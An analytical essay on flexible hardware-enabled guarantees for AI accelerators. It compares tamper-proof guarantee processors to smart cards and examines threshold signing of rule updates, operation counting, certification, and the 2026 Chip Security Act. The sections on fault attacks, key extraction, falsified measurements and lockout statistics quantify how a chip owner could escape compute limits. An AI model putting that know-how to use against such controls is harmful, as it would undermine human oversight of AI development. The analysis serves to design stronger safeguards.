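Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, develop an idea of David Dalrymple's. They would seal each AI accelerator, the chip that does the heavy computation for training and running AI models, in an enclosure with a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect and encrypt the data and sign statements about what the accelerator had computed. In some configurations it could also block computations that break a rule.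 If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the accelerator by blowing many tiny fuses on it.

The designers want the rules to change as AI does. The guarantee processor might require new firmware (its built-in software) every three months and stop the accelerator if none arrives. Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, wanted to be able to change policies "really quite fast, like every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an emergency. Nobody can review or certify new code in ten minutes, so an emergency update should only change settings within limits that reviewers have already approved.

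Petrie and colleagues write that the devices "would have to be made fully open source and auditable" for rival states to trust them. Card makers mostly keep their designs secret, and certification rewards them for doing so.

Dalrymple is most confident about software. He cites a project by DARPA, the US military research agency, as evidence that engineers can build systems "completely free of exploitable bugs", and he expects AI to make the necessary proofs much cheaper. Thales's proof of its virtual machine partly supports him, but it applies only if the applets have been verified and the processor works as specified. Dalrymple is less sure that anyone can secure the hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure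 enclosures", though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

### How close a precedent smart cards are

A guarantee processor closely resembles a smart card, though neither Dalrymple's talk nor Petrie and Aarne's technical report mentions smart cards. It would accept new code or rules after sale, as a card accepts applets, and would hold a private key that other parties trust for as long as the chip is in use. Its owner may also be the attacker, can work on the device undisturbed, and could be a state with thousands of specialists.

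For verification, the biggest difference between smart cards and AI chips is memory. Shortage of RAM was the usual argument for verifying applets off the card. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that could recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. One of their algorithms needs a log of about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million accelerators. A designer with that much memory has no reason to rely on someone else's tool for verification.

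Unlike a smart card, an enclosure with a battery can also respond while the main power is off, and it can erase the keys before an attacker reaches the silicon. But a modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a two-centimetre copper wall over a 700-watt chip would be 42 °C hotter on the inside than on the outside. It also warns that hot accelerators may affect the calibration of the tamper sensors.

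The rules may need much less than a general-purpose virtual machine. A limit on training needs only a number and an expiry date, without objects, arrays or shared interfaces. More ambitious rules, such as compulsory safety tests during training, need general-purpose code, and the 2024 design allows for a large AI model that judges compliance.

A smart card mainly protects data that it holds. An AI chip is harder to secure because its guarantee processor must also assess what a much larger computer beside it is doing, and the owner may feed it false readings.

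The main alternatives to smart cards as a precedent are sealed cryptographic coprocessors such as IBM's, the trusted platform modules and Intel Management Engine in PCs, and games consoles, whose owners have often attacked the software signature check. The coprocessors are a better model than smart cards for the enclosure. Smart cards seem the closest precedent for code that several parties supply after sale to a device held by an attacker.

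### A design to test the decisions on

Suppose a guarantee processor on its own chip shares an enclosure with one accelerator and handles all the accelerator's network traffic. The only rule it enforces is that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model without a licence. Five countries control the updates. The published designs partly answer each question that a card designer would ask.

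| Decision | What the designers propose | What they leave to later design |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign rules | A set number of parties, probably major states | The exact number, and what to do if someone steals or deletes a signing key |
| Where to verify rules | Signature check on the chip, public source code | A formal rule language and a check of each rule's content |
| What to check at run time | Data traffic, operation counts, expiry dates | Reliable automatic checks for more complex rules |
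| Which faults are in scope | Voltage glitches, lasers, opening the enclosure | The attack cost per chip that counts as secure enough |
| What to certify | A process like the one for cryptographic coprocessors | A standard that fits AI chips |
| What to do after a key leaks | Erase keys on tampering, inspect chips at random | How to revoke one identity or repair a whole fleet |

### Signing and verifying the rules

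Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip accept an update only if k of n parties have signed it. If four of the five states must sign, a thief needs four keys, and any two states can block a change by refusing. If three must sign, a thief needs three keys, and blocking takes three refusals. Raising k makes theft harder but blocking easier, because the number of keys a thief needs and the number of refusals needed to block a change always add up to n + 1.

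Obstruction matters because the rules expire. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes letting a smaller group extend the current rules if the states cannot all agree on new ones. But that group could then sign stricter rules for everyone and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. As one remedy, the paper suggests keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and refuses to approve two conflicting versions, but it leaves the details to further research.

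In the example, new firmware and changes to the list of signers need four signatures, while a new compute limit within a fixed range needs three. Petrie and Aarne suggest such graded thresholds. If the rules expire without agreement, the chip runs only small computations instead of stopping. This fallback should be a setting in the current firmware. The 2024 design would have let chips return at any time to a permanently approved older version, but Petrie and Aarne later acknowledged that nobody could then patch a flaw in that version without the users' cooperation.

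The compute limit can arrive as a signed table containing a number, a version and an expiry date. The firmware interprets this table, so there is no bytecode to verify, just as on a card that accepts only data. The firmware only has to check the signatures, the table's length, and whether each value is in its permitted range.

If later rules need code, the chip should verify it itself. By Leroy's formula, verifying a method with ten times the stack, variables and branch targets of his example needs (150 + 450 + 3) × 500 = 301,500 bytes of memory, about 1% of the space that the log of operations may take. A simpler solution is a rule language without memory references, so that no rule can forge one.

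Public source code allows a better outside check than the report and hashes that eSIM developers pass on. According to the 2024 design, the chip's owner could compile the firmware from source. If the build tools always produce identical bytes from the same source, the owner and all five states can each compile it and compare the result with the update.

These checks do not show whether a rule is legitimate. A well-formed rule could make every chip report its location, just as a well-typed SIM applet can send out the phone's. Dalrymple wanted the signers to be able to permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably can't enforce such limits. Somebody would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language and enforce the definitions in firmware that nobody could ever correct. The rule table reduces the risk because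 three signers can change only the compute limit, but four can still replace the firmware and add anything they like.

### Checking the accelerator's work

To enforce the limit, each guarantee processor needs a count of the operations used to produce the data it receives. A single running total would count some of them twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. B reports a total of 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, although only 3,000 operations were performed.

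Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each processor keep a separate count for every accelerator that may have contributed. When data arrives, the processor keeps the higher of the incoming count and its own for each accelerator. In the example, A then records 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

A developer could still stop training just below the limit and load the half-trained model into a new run as if it were ordinary data. The processor therefore has to log data from outside the cluster and either delay it or require an auditor's approval.

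The count also depends on honest measurements of the accelerator. One way to check them is for the guarantee processor to repeat a random sample of the work. With the power of one computing unit in 192, it could recompute about 0.5%. If the owner falsified 100 equal blocks of work, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰ = 41%.

With 1,000 false blocks, it would be 99.5%. This assumes that the owner cannot predict the sample or show the processor data other than what the accelerator used. Petrie and Aarne list falsified memory readings among the threats that still need study.

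The guarantee processor's software needs run-time protection too. The part that reads network data and rule tables should have no access to the memory that holds the chip's private key, so that a mistake in handling that data does not expose the key that identifies the chip.

### Faults, certification and a stolen key

The owner supplies the chip's power and cooling, so voltage and temperature attacks are in scope even if the enclosure stays shut. Laser attacks are also in scope, because a state may get through the enclosure without triggering the sensors. Petrie and Aarne already ask for protection against voltage glitches and for processors that run in step and check each other. The most valuable targets are the signature check, the clock, the stored version number and the comparison with the compute limit.

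Petrie and Aarne's sample code for the signature check counts the valid signatures and returns true or false. The code is only an illustration, but a chip that worked this way would represent the consent of four states as a single value, which one fault could reverse. Requiring more signers would not make this fault harder to inject, though it does make key theft harder. The firmware should therefore check the original signatures again before using an update.

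For certification, Petrie and Aarne point to FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic devices. When they wrote in 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held its highest rating. A certificate for the example design should also cover hostile rules and a hostile owner as threats that the chip must withstand. If it assumed somebody had verified every rule in advance, it would have the same gap as the Java Card profiles.

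Frequent updates make certification harder, since a laboratory evaluates one version of the firmware. If the rules are data, the laboratory can evaluate the whole permitted range of compute limits once, and a new limit within that range needs no new evaluation. The usual points score for attacks also needs adjusting, because it counts only one repetition, while the owner of a fleet of chips can repeat an attack thousands of times.

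The owner could still extract one chip's private key by exploiting a software error, if the attack never triggers the enclosure's sensors. A program on another computer could then pose as the chip, as one did with the Kigen key, and certify that a huge model had taken little computation. Other chips might also send it model weights encrypted for the real chip. The counting method limits the damage slightly, because uncompromised processors keep the highest count they have received for each accelerator. The program can't lower a count that has already reached them, but it can still hide computation that was never reported to them.

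Petrie and Aarne's technical report does not describe how to revoke a stolen identity. In the example design, every chip has its own key and a certificate that expires with its licence after three months. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of AI chips and data centres, so inspectors could insist on seeing a chip before anyone renewed a suspect certificate. Such inspections would be impractical for millions of phones and meters. If the same flaw affects the whole fleet, the maker should still follow the recovery order recommended for eSIM chips, with revocation last.

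### A fault that succeeds once in a million tries

How much protection the chip gets from a low fault rate depends on the number of chips and on what happens after a failed attempt. The following calculation makes four assumptions:

- A fault in the signature check lets the owner install any rules, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of one in a million.
- The owner can make one attempt every ten seconds on each chip, through the power supply.
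- The owner has 5,000 chips and can attack them all at once.
- The chip detects every failed attempt.

The owner can then make 8,640 attempts a day on one chip, and the average time to success is 116 days. With 5,000 chips, the owner makes 43 million attempts a day. The first success comes after about 33 minutes on average, and the attack succeeds on about 43 chips on the first day. After 80 days, half the chips are no longer bound by the rules.

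If each chip permanently disables itself after L failed attempts, the chance of breaking any one chip is about L in a million. With a lockout after 100 failures, the owner of 5,000 chips can expect to break 5,000 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 chips.

| Lockout after | Chance of breaking a given chip | Expected number broken out of 5,000 | Chance of breaking at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lockout, one year of attempts | 96% | 4,787 | practically certain |
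| 1,000 failures | 0.1% | 5 | 99% |
| 100 failures | 0.01% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 failures | 0.001% | 0.05 | 5% |

A lockout after 100 failures would defeat an owner who wants to use the fleet without limits, because almost all of the chips would be destroyed. It protects a secret shared by every chip much less well, because an owner willing to sacrifice the fleet would have a 39% chance of obtaining the secret if a similar fault revealed it. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction, noting that stealing data may take only one device, while escaping a licensing rule could mean modifying thousands or millions. This is a strong reason to put no shared secrets on the chips.

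A temporary lockout is much weaker. If the chip pauses for an hour after every ten failures, the owner can still make about 234 attempts a day on each chip, or 1.2 million across the fleet. At that rate, the owner breaks more than one chip a day without losing any.

Assuming that the chip detects every failure is optimistic. If it detects only 1% of them, a limit of 100 allows about 10,000 attempts per chip, which take 28 hours. The owner can then expect to break 50 chips.

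The success rate may also improve with practice. Suppose the owner uses up 1,000 chips searching for better settings, making 100,000 attempts in total. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 9.5%. If the owner learns settings from that success that work once in 100 tries, they can break about 63% of the remaining 4,000 chips before they lock. An independent second check would lower the initial rate to one in a trillion, and random delays would make the settings harder to reuse.

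A strict limit can also harm honest owners. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run by Meta in which 16,000 accelerators had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one per chip every five years. These interruptions show that faults are routine in a large fleet, although they were not tamper alarms. Suppose, pessimistically, that each chip raises false alarms at random, averaging one a year over a five-year life. A lockout after ten alarms would destroy about 159 of an honest owner's 5,000 chips, or 3%. A lockout after 100 would destroy practically none, so it seems the better choice here.

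The chip should count only signs of physical attack, such as a sensor alarm or a disagreement between processors running in lockstep. If it also counted updates with invalid signatures, a saboteur with network access could destroy the fleet by sending them. Petrie and colleagues would similarly keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

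### Prototypes and official programmes in late 2026

The 2024 design came with an open-source proof of concept, which was still being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power consumption. Both are starting points for research, and neither provides evidence of how well a finished enclosure or signature check would withstand a determined owner.

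ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the 2025 designs. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, calls for a three-year, roughly $30 million public programme to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then develop further. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which looks ambitious given their own estimates. They expected a retrofitted version to take two to four years if integration proved easy. For guarantee processors built into the accelerators, they allowed 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work until the new chips had displaced the old ones in frontier AI development. Counting from April 2025, that period would end between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

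US lawmakers were considering a narrower requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters add a way to detect whether advanced AI chips have been smuggled to forbidden destinations. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

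Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and would accept software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. If the Commerce Department chose audits, an exporter could comply without a guarantee processor or updatable rules. The final text of the defence bill was due in December.
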